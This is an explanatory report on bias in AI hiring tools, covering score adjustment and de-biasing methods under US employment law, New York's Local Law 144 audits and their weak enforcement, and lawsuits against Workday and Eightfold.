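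The committee mainly argued that the test predicted performance only modestly, and that its mistakes fell mostly on the group with lower scores. In one study of working carpenters, 8 of the 16 good Black carpenters had failing scores, compared with 11 of the 71 good white ones. Opponents could cite the same study, because 5 of the 13 Black carpenters who passed were poor workers, compared with 9 of the 69 white ones. An employer looking at everyone who passed would conclude that the test is too generous to Black applicants, while a good Black carpenter would find it too harsh. Both would be reading the figures correctly, and only a much more accurate test, or one on which the groups scored alike, would satisfy them.

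The committee recommended keeping some form of score adjustment but objected to how the service reported the results. The service did not tell employers how large the adjustment was or tell applicants that there had been one, which the committee called deceptive.

Political decisions ended within-group scoring. According to the National Academies, the Justice Department broke with other federal agencies over race-conscious employment practices in 1981, after a change of administration. In 1986 it challenged within-group scoring as disparate treatment, and the Labor Department later suspended the practice. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress forbade employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The same statute wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so Congress asked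 employers to avoid unjustified disparities while banning the most accurate tool for doing so.

### Using group membership only to build the model

Vendors get around the ban by using data on race and sex to build a model but not to score applicants. One way to do this is to remove features, and computer scientists have developed two methods that are more systematic.

In constrained training, the software looks for an accurate model and a small gap at the same time. A simple version minimizes this sum:

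prediction error + λ × |selection rate of men − selection rate of women|

If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary model. Raising λ narrows the gap but allows more errors. Alternatively, the vendor can set a limit, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and have the software find the most accurate model that meets it. In the game example, that model would still give a little weight to reaction speed.

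In the other method, the vendor first trains a program, called an encoder, to rewrite each applicant's data so that it reveals as little as possible about the person's group. Any model built on the rewritten data should then select the groups at about equal rates. Raghavan and colleagues see vendors' removal of features as a crude version of the same idea.

The table applies each method to the game.

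| Method | Impact ratio | Correlation with performance | Keeps the original ranking within each sex? | Uses the applicant's sex when scoring? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group scoring | 1.0 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | Banned since 1991 |
| Constrained training (ratio of at least 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.29 | No | No | Disputed |
| Removing reaction speed | 0.90 | 0.27 | No | No | Disputed |
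| Removing all information about sex | 1.0 | 0.25 | No | No | Disputed |

To close the gap completely, as in the last row, the model has to mark fast reactions down slightly, because men are also slightly better at the problem-solving part. Of two women with otherwise identical results, the slower one would rank higher, even though fast reactions go with slightly better sales. A vendor that can't consider an applicant's sex has to correct for it through other features, so some applicants lose out for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

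### Whether the cure is itself discrimination

The legal case for these methods is that the finished model applies the same formula to everyone. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022), a law review article, defends constrained training, its preferred method, as a "Goldilocks" solution that reduces bias while complying with Title VII. It draws an analogy with auditing procedures that the law already accepts. Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court that had considered the question when they wrote.

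The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a much harder line, arguing in its June 2026 opinion that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of whichever group loses places. On that reasoning, a vendor that drops a feature because it lowers Black applicants' selection rate has discriminated against white applicants, even though the model is never given anyone's race. A challenger could also argue that retraining a model to close a gap "otherwise alters" test results, which the 1991 Act forbids.

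The office's position looks weaker for changes a vendor makes before anyone applies. In *Ricci*, the firefighters had already taken the exam, so discarding the results denied particular people promotions they had earned. The majority also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race. For its broader claim about neutral measures, the office cites, among other things, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, but that dissent is not binding law.

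An employer that wants to reduce a disparity is therefore safest if the vendor changes the model before it is used, applies the same formula and cut-off to everybody, and can give a job-related reason for each feature it keeps or drops. Rescoring people who have already applied is much riskier. The EEOC has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on when an employer that found an adverse impact could take voluntary measures that considered race or sex. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

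### When not de-biasing becomes a risk

Doing nothing also carries a legal risk, because an employer with a valid tool can still lose in court if it refused a less discriminatory alternative. Raghavan and colleagues point out that finding an alternative used to be slow and expensive because someone had to design a new test. With a machine learning model that has many features, a vendor can try out alternatives almost for free. They argue that if one of these reduces the disparity without much loss of accuracy, de-biasing may itself count as the less discriminatory alternative, and an employer that neglects it may be liable. This would also explain why vendors aim for the four-fifths rule even when they could defend a disparity by showing that the tool is valid.

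Later research has strengthened the argument by finding that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but differ in their predictions for individuals and groups, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. Black et al. (2024) conclude that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, there is almost always a less discriminatory one that performs equally well, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They want the law to impose a duty to search. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, adds that alternatives matter before the applicant has to produce one, because it makes little sense for an employer to call a model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate and fairer one.

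King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, agree that employers have rarely adopted less discriminatory alternatives, but explain this differently. They argue that well-meaning employers hold back because the law also prohibits reverse discrimination. If this is right, a duty to search for alternatives would achieve little unless the law also protected employers that acted on what they found.

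### What counts as a less discriminatory model

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how the original argument would work in court and shows that figures alone aren't enough to establish whether one model is a better alternative to another. Given the data, anyone can write a rule that selects exactly the successful people in the employer's old records and every recent applicant. That rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among recent applicants, but it would be useless for the next applicant. No clear line separates it from a complicated model that has partly memorized its data.

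Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they held back. In a lawsuit, both sides have already seen all the data, so there is none left for such a test. Laufer and his co-authors therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Other things being equal, a simple model is more trustworthy than a complex one because it is less likely to have memorized its data.

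Suppose a vendor had two models that looked equally fair in development and picked one at random. A year of real applications then shows that the other would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues think it would be wrong to hold the employer liable based on data nobody had at the time, but reasonable to consider the new data when deciding which model the employer should use from now on.

They also test two excuses an employer might offer. One is that an accurate model must have a disparity. This is true of a perfect model if one group really contains more suitable people, but it stops being true at a level of accuracy that is still very high. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of suitable people it selects minus λ times the share of unsuitable people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad choice. A model with no disparity can be at least as useful as the original whenever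 the original's usefulness is no higher than

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are suitable, with b₁ the larger. Take two groups of 100, with 40 suitable people in the first and 30 in the second, and let λ be 1. A perfect model selects 40 and 30. It could equalize the selection rates by also selecting ten of the 130 unsuitable people, all from the second group, which would lower its usefulness from 1 to 0.92. Hiring tools are far less useful than that. A tool that selected 47% of suitable people and 23% of unsuitable ones would have a usefulness of 0.24.

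The result shows that a disparity is rarely mathematically necessary. But the calculation assumes that the employer already knows who is suitable, so it doesn't show that anyone can find the better model.

Laufer and colleagues answer the other excuse, that searching takes too much computing. They prove that an employer with the same full knowledge of the population could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model, even though finding the exact one can be infeasible.

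They then tried a simple search on two public datasets, one on income and one on credit. They trained many similar models by resampling the data or changing the random starting point. From each batch of 100, they chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people and checked it on another set. On the income data, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose slightly with one type and fell with another. The search produced no significant improvement on the credit data, which were much scarcer and had little disparity to begin with.

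For a tool that advances 40% of men and 30% of women, narrowing the gap by one percentage point would raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.77, and narrowing it by 4.5 points would raise it to 0.85. A search that takes little effort may therefore get a borderline tool past the four-fifths rule, but probably not one with a ratio of 0.5. The model chosen often wasn't the fairest when tested on new people. Employers searching in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and the researchers warn against punishing them for this.

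This is harder with hiring data because a vendor like pymetrics typically had only 50 to 100 strong performers to learn from. That is too few to tell a model with a correlation of 0.31 from one with 0.27, so whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose, whether that is an employer trying to show that the fairer model is worse or an applicant trying to show that it is as good. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a formal test of the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Under its definition, an alternative must be at least as accurate for *each* group, which would rule out a model that closed the gap by judging one group less accurately.

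### The argument after June 2026

Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers were supposed to look for suitable alternatives as part of a validity study. The change in federal policy would shift that work to applicants. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an applicant would need specific evidence that an available alternative had less impact and served the employer's purpose equally well. Applicants could rarely produce that evidence without access to the model or the employer's performance records.

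Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect defendants to use the opinion's arguments. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Illinois, Maryland, New York and New Jersey have strengthened disparate impact liability or written it into their own law. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's attorney general among the regulators that have told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives while developing algorithms.

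The original argument therefore still holds for private lawsuits and in several states, but an employer can no longer assume that de-biasing is the cautious choice. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates even the decision whether to keep testing for adverse impact, since an employer that finds a disparity must act on it or explain why it didn't.

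### Passing the rule without fixing the tool

A vendor that adjusts a model until it passes the four-fifths rule may be hiding a defect. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives equal weight to a word puzzle and a number puzzle whose scores are uncorrelated. The word puzzle correlates with job performance at 0.30 for men and 0.05 for women, while the number puzzle correlates at 0.05 for men and 0.30 for women. Women score 0.8 standard deviations lower than men on the number puzzle, although they do the job equally well.

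| | Impact ratio for women (top 30% advance) | Correlation for men | Correlation for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both puzzles | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Word puzzle only | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Removing the number puzzle takes the tool from clearly failing the rule to passing it perfectly. But the tool now chooses among women almost at random, and the bias audit would show only the improvement. Raghavan and colleagues warn that meeting the rule is no substitute for examining how a tool causes harm.

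One fair defense of tuning is that the feature a vendor removes is sometimes what made the tool inaccurate. In the reaction-speed example, the game made men look better at selling than they were, and dropping the feature removed that error. The measured loss of accuracy may also be misleading, because if managers' reviews are biased against women, a model that matches the reviews less closely may judge women better. It is also hard to justify advancing women at half the rate of men while the vendor looks for the cause of the disparity.

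That answer is convincing only if the vendor checks which kind of case it has. It should find out why the groups scored differently and compare the tool's validity for each group before and after the change, using people whose data was not used to build the model. Few vendors have enough performance data to do this for a single employer. Without that data, a higher impact ratio shows that more women advance, but not that the tool has become better at identifying women who would do the job well.

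### The five recommendations since 2020

Raghavan and colleagues ended their paper with five recommendations, including more transparency, because policymakers can't oversee practices that vendors keep to themselves. Transparency has improved somewhat. New York requires employers to publish audit summaries, and HireVue now explains its methods at length. The most revealing disclosure came from pymetrics, which let researchers study its records, though the disparities they found may make other vendors less willing to do the same.

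They also wanted vendors to monitor measures other than disparate impact, such as differential validity. New York's law doesn't require this. The EU's AI Act comes closer. It will require vendors of hiring systems to tell employers, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups of people.

Their third recommendation was to recognize the limits of outcome measures, which need representative data and information about race and sex that employers don't always have. The EU's Act will let vendors use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The EEOC, by contrast, has proposed abolishing employers' yearly reports on the race and sex of their staff, which would also end the related record-keeping, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Seyfarth reports Commissioner Kotagal's objection that employers need such data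 for disparate impact analyses and validation studies. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so an auditor could still calculate impact ratios without them, but employers might keep fewer of the records needed to study validity by group.

One suggestion is to reconsider the legal standards of validity, because a model can predict performance through correlations that are ethically troubling. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes a single framework for agencies and courts to use in judging algorithmic selection tools. The federal government has also reconsidered the standards, but to relax them. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible" and would presume that selection procedures are job-related. An unexplained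 correlation with reaction time would pass that standard more easily than the old one.

Finally, they urged vendors to explore de-biasing and the EEOC to clarify how the law applies to it. At least the large vendors that describe their methods have explored it, and the EEOC offered some clarity for a while. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) recalls that the agency began applying existing law to hiring technology under her leadership. In May 2023 it said in guidance that employers could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development. The agency removed that guidance from its website in January 2025, and the Justice Department's opinion now points employers in nearly the opposite direction.

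## Publishing the results and enforcing the duty to audit

An employer that finishes an audit under Local Law 144 has to post a summary on its website but doesn't have to send a copy to the city. The department that enforces the law keeps no public register of audits and has fined few employers, if any. Most of the pressure on employers and vendors now comes from lawsuits, which give them reasons both to test their tools and to keep the results private.

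### Finding the reports

Gerchick and colleagues collected their 116 audits by reading employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and by searching the web for phrases from earlier audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that gap may be lawful, because such software doesn't always score people and the city's definition of a covered tool is narrow.

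In 2024 the team also noticed that employers and auditors were overwriting old audits by posting each new one at the same web address. This is probably legal, since employers have to post only their most recent audit. But an applicant rejected in 2023 who consults a lawyer a year later may find only the newer figures. The researchers began saving permanent copies. They still had to drop one report from their dataset because it disappeared from its website before they had checked their figures against it.

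The reports were PDFs, slide presentations and web pages. The team wrote software to extract the tables and entered figures by hand where that failed. A city official who wanted to compare employers would have to do the same work.

### What the reports leave out

Employers must state when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not identify that date in 86% of the audits. Without it, readers can't tell whether an employer used the tool for months before auditing it. The date also matters when an employer relies on other companies' data, because only an employer that has never used the tool may do so without contributing its own data.

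In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for. The law doesn't require employers to disclose this, but the pymetrics records showed how much adverse impact can differ between positions. Four audits did not name the auditor. The reports also often lacked a version number for the software, which makes it harder to tell whether a rise in an impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.86 between two yearly audits came from improvements to the tool or from a different group of applicants.

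Different employers also posted identical results, as JetBlue and Citizens did for HireVue tools. All the duplicates the team found were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, but it could not establish what caused each one. Some duplicates were within a single report, which gave the same selection rates for a tool at several cut-offs. A higher cut-off normally reduces the number of people selected, so the identical rates need an explanation.

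### Claims that go beyond the figures

When the law took effect, some news coverage said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Several companies have described their audits in similar terms. Warden AI, an auditing firm, published a dashboard for the vendor Beamery that marked results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", but the audit used only test data, so it couldn't show how real applicants to Beamery's customers fared.

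Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues could not find in the public version how many applicants were in each group, or whether the audit had excluded applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

In a third example, an auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool on anything. Outsiders can't tell from the published audits whether the firm is too lenient or its clients chose not to post failing audits.

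### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarize its findings in some detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells the audits the law requires and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI may also have done some of the audits that the Comptroller's staff criticized.

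The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. To test whether complaints reached it, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's hotline, about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never got to the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

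The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, using lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These violations are only potential, and one company could have several, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law. All 32 had published something, which probably makes them more law-abiding than average. The review couldn't detect employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

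According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the technical experts available to it at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The Comptroller's staff presumed that the department's other reviews had the same weakness.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received very few complaints, but this is weak support for its view because three out of four test calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know what software an employer uses. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint process, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools.

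Citing limited resources, the agency refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than most of its promises, because a better hotline won't help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

### Enforcement in 2026

WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for investigations that depend on data. Samuel Levine, the commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. As commissioner, he can issue subpoenas, which could reveal what software an employer uses and how much weight its recruiters give the score.

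The department's most visible work in 2026 has concerned prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. As of November, it does not seem to have announced any fines under Local Law 144. The Comptroller's staff described earlier enforcement as rare and poorly documented, so the department may have issued warnings that it did not publicize. A private warning may lead one employer to comply, but other employers are unlikely to hear of it.

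The law still led some employers to give up AI hiring tools while nobody was enforcing it. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because the human screening that replaced the tools requires no audit.

### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can sue without waiting for a regulator. The most important case so far is against Workday, whose software helps employers manage hiring. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

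Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). The EEOC had supported Mobley, citing guidance on hiring software that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective.

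Workday has lost most of the main legal arguments since then. In March 2026, Lin rejected its claim that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reports. She ruled in June that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin has also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers, saying in January that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

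The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. It also asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

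Workday says that employers made all the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to turn on, and that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from both 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is weak evidence either way, since most applications end in rejection or silence. Workday's complaint about missing evidence is more serious. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

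No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. If Lin breaks up the groups, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford a statistician to examine the software.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants, one of them Erin Kistler, sued Eightfold, another hiring vendor, in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains their claim that Eightfold creates "hidden credit reports" on job seekers. The claim does not depend on discrimination. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers and lenders. Applicants covered by the Act can see their reports and dispute mistakes.

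Eightfold's software predicts who will suit a job and labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs in the class action say the company did not give them proper disclosure or get their consent. They want the court to declare this unlawful and order Eightfold to stop.

The case is now in federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge in April to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not a reporting agency because it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyzes information that applicants themselves provide. That defense is plausible if Eightfold uses only the application, but less so if it adds other data. Federal guidance from 2024 might have helped the plaintiffs, but the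 government withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. At the start of October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case as a test of whether the FCRA applies to such scores.

If the plaintiffs won, vendors would have to take reasonable steps to keep each person's report accurate. That calls for a different kind of check from calculating an impact ratio, which a win would not require. Columbia News Service pictured an Eightfold audit among those produced under Local Law 144, but applicants can't learn from such an audit what a company has recorded about them.

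### Who has to audit

Neither lawsuit has created a legal duty to audit. But after the Workday case, vendors can no longer assume that only their customers will be sued, so they have their own reason to test their tools. Employers remain responsible for their hiring decisions whether or not Workday loses. If Workday persuades the court that employers make all the decisions, employers will find it even harder to blame the vendor.

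The plaintiffs in the case have also had trouble getting applicants' data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court could not force Workday to hand it over because, under Workday's contract, each customer owns the data on its own applicants. But *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that when the plaintiffs demanded data from employers, some told them to ask Workday. The court encouraged everyone to cooperate.

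An employer that relies on the vendor's tests may therefore use a tool that nobody has checked on that employer's applicants. It makes sense for the vendor to test the model before selling it and after every update, and for the employer to check selection rates for its own jobs.

### Whether employers are afraid to look

A published impact ratio of 0.6 gives a plaintiff evidence that is otherwise hard to get, and an employer that changes its tool because of that ratio now risks being accused of disparate treatment.

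The city's penalties do little to offset these risks. Suppose that each year the city caught one in a hundred of the employers that should have had an audit but didn't, and fined each the maximum for 30 days of use. Each fine would be $44,000, so ignoring the law would cost an employer an average of $440 a year. Almost any audit would cost more than that, even without counting the legal risk from what it might reveal.

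Cathy O'Neil has lost clients, and other auditors report that clients paid for audits and never posted them, which suggests that fear keeps some employers from publishing results. Auditors have an interest in telling lawmakers that employers need more pressure, but their accounts agree with one another and are consistent with how few bad results are public. Nobody knows how many employers skip the audit altogether out of fear.

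Avoiding an audit is still risky, since an employer can be liable for a disparity it never measured. The Workday plaintiffs have advanced their case without a published audit showing a disparity.

### Legal privilege

Employers can reduce the risk by having lawyers direct the tests. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made for legal advice from disclosure to the other side, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge applied it to Workday's bias tests. The plaintiffs had sought the data, code and results, arguing that data scientists had written the code and that a company can't make technical work secret by involving a lawyer.

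The judge sided with Workday. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, explains why. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were run to inform legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. The company had mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that it had not given up the privilege by doing so, because it had not used the results to defend itself in court. Judge Lin let the ruling stand in June.

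The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts about who applied and who advanced. According to PYMNTS's summary of a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. A company that wants to tell a court its tests found no bias will probably have to reveal those tests. The audit that New York requires is unlikely to qualify for privilege, because its purpose is to comply with a regulation and the employer must publish a summary. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to keep private legal testing separate from compliance audits.

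This arrangement could make hiring fairer if a company uses the private tests to find a disparity, fixes it and then commissions the public audit. The company could equally use the tests to learn which period, job or cut-off will make the public audit look best. Either way, the public sees only the final audit. Privilege also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while refusing to show rejected applicants the results, as Workday has done. Applicants have little reason to rely on such advertising.

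### Safe harbors

A safe harbor would limit the liability of companies that test openly, if they meet certain conditions. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a mild version, which would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had carried out the assessments and other duties the law required. A federal judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, after the AI company xAI challenged the law and the Justice Department joined in, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The legislature replaced the law the following month, so nobody found out whether the presumption would have encouraged testing.

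Federal lending law offers a narrower model. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results confidential if it corrects the problems it finds. The rule protects only tests that generate new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, not statistics drawn from the lender's existing files. A similar rule for hiring would protect altered-résumé tests but not impact ratios, so plaintiffs would keep their main source of evidence.

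A safe harbor would be dangerous under Local Law 144 as it stands, because an employer could gain legal protection with an audit based on random numbers or on other companies' applicants. Lawmakers would first have to raise the audit standard, and they should protect only employers that fix the problems their audits reveal.

### Ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues end their study with ten recommendations for future laws that require audits.

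| Failure | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Audits are hard to find, keep and compare | 1. Create a central public register, and a standard web address on each employer's site |
| | 2. Keep old audits online when new ones appear |
| | 3. Use a standard format that software can read, with the tool's version, date of first use and data period |
| Audits measure too little | 4. Cover more groups, such as those based on age, disability and pregnancy |
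| | 5. Give auditors greater access to the tool |
| | 6. Report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and show how much they could change the ratios |
| | 7. Explain how the auditor combined the data, and measure disparities across the whole range of scores |
| Companies overstate the results | 8. Set published rules for turning results into an overall verdict |
| Nothing has to happen afterwards | 9. Name the people responsible, and explain how the company acts on audit findings |
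| | 10. Make employers register an audit before using the tool, check that they comply, and penalize those that don't |

Employers and regulators can object to almost all of these changes because of their cost. That objection is weak for the first three, because an employer that already has the figures needs only to upload them in a fixed format and leave them there. Measuring disparities at many cut-offs takes a few more lines of code. Greater access, more groups and real enforcement would cost much more, and the department has already cited its resources as a reason not to look for violations on its own. A register would lower the cost of enforcement, since an official could see at once whose audit had expired. It wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly believe they are exempt, unless they also had to register their claim to an exemption.

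Vendors object that greater access could expose trade secrets. Remote testing would largely address this concern, and the objection is very weak when an auditor wants only selection rates, which reveal almost nothing about how the software works. An employer that doesn't want applicants to know its exact cut-off could publish ratios at several cut-offs without saying which one it uses.

The privacy objection is stronger. Some employers already refuse to collect data on race and sex, and many applicants would be even more reluctant to disclose a disability or a pregnancy. Detailed tables could also identify people. If a report showed that the only Native American woman who applied for a job had been rejected, her colleagues might work out who she was. To prevent this, an employer could give the regulator the full table and publish one without the smallest groups. To test for disability bias,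 using altered applications would often work better than asking every applicant whether they have a disability.

Recommendation 8 could do harm if lawmakers adopted it before the others. An official "pass" based on pooled data and a median cut-off would mislead more people than the current tables do. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals need agreement on questions researchers have not settled, and that all ten together would probably not be enough. They leave open, for example, how to stop an employer from trying several auditors and publishing the most favorable result. A register could help if employers had to enter each auditor's name before the audit began.

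### Judging a published audit

A reader with a few minutes can check most published audits with six questions, in this order:

1. Who hired the auditor, and does the auditor sell them anything else?
2. Did the tool assess real applicants, or did the auditor use test data?
3. Were they this employer's applicants, for the job in question, in the past year or so?
4. Did the auditor use the employer's real cut-off, and compare each group with the one that had the highest rate?
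5. How many applicants did the auditor leave out because their race or sex was unknown?
6. Does the employer or vendor claim more than these answers support?

JetBlue's report on HireVue tools is an example of what readers can infer from published audits. DCI did the audit, and HireVue had announced in 2023 that it had hired DCI to meet New York's requirements. DCI's client was therefore probably HireVue, the company selling the tools, which the law allows. Several of the results match those that Citizens posted, most likely because the audits pooled data from multiple employers. Employers may pool only historical data, so the results probably come from real applicants.

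But they were probably not all JetBlue's, and the report doesn't show how many were. DCI's HireVue audits for JetBlue and other employers also included impact ratios above 1, so the comparison group did not always have the highest selection rate. The report gives JetBlue applicants some evidence of how HireVue's tools treated applicants at a group of companies, but not of how they treat applicants at JetBlue.

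## What an audit of past outcomes cannot show

Suppose an employer's report raised no concerns on any of those six questions. An auditor who does no other work for the company examined the past year's applicants for one job, used the employer's real cut-off and knew everyone's race and sex. The calculations are correct, and every impact ratio is above 0.9. A reader can tell that the tool advanced each group at a similar rate last year, but not whether it rejects good applicants, whether next year's results will be similar, or whether it is better than the recruiters who did the work before.

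### The limits of outcome measures

Raghavan and colleagues argued in 2019 that any measure based on outcomes has limited power, including impact ratios and tests of differential validity. An audit's result holds only for the kind of applicants the auditor examined. If the employer opens a warehouse in another state or starts recruiting at different colleges, the impact ratio can change even though the tool has not.

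Employers also typically don't collect data on some protected characteristics, such as sexual orientation. Without that data, an auditor can't calculate whether a tool puts gay applicants at a disadvantage, however many applications the records cover.

Selection rates also don't show whether each predictor is appropriate. A model might learn to mark down applicants who use a certain email provider because a few employees who used it performed badly. If the provider is equally popular among men and women and among all racial groups, the impact ratios will be close to 1, even though the employer is rejecting people because of their email addresses. If the provider's users are mostly over 50, the model also disadvantages older applicants, but New York's audit doesn't cover age.

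### How rejected applicants would have performed

An employer finds out how well people work only after hiring them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the employer hires the 200 whom the tool recommends, and 120 of them turn out to be good at the job. The tool could be useful or nearly useless:

| | Useful tool | Nearly useless tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers among the 200 hired | 120 | 120 |
| Good workers among the 800 rejected | 80 | 400 |
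| Share of all good workers whom the tool found | 60% | 23% |
| Share that a lottery would have found | 20% | 20% |

The employer has the same records in both cases, because it sees only the top row. The impact ratio doesn't help either, since it depends on how many women advanced and not on which ones. It could be 1.0 even if most of the 400 good workers the tool rejected were women.

A validation study of only the people hired can understate how well scores predict performance among all applicants. If scores correlate with performance at 0.4 among all applicants and the employer hires the top 30% by score, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.22, because their scores are all fairly high. Psychologists can correct for this, but only by assuming that scores relate to performance in the same way among rejected applicants, whom nobody has observed at work.

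The employer could learn more by interviewing 40 of the 800 rejected applicants, chosen at random. It would expect to meet about four good workers in the first case and about 20 in the second. Interviews predict job performance imperfectly, but a difference that large would be hard to miss. The employer would have to hire some of these applicants to be certain.

### What a ranking does to the people who read it

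Many tools rank applicants, while the law and most methods of reducing bias treat the outcome as a yes or a no. Raghavan and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule has no clear equivalent for rankings, so vendors may pick a cut-off score and apply the rule there. Computer scientists have proposed constraints on rankings, and LinkedIn used a similar approach to diversify its search results, but none of these methods was generally accepted when Raghavan and colleagues wrote.

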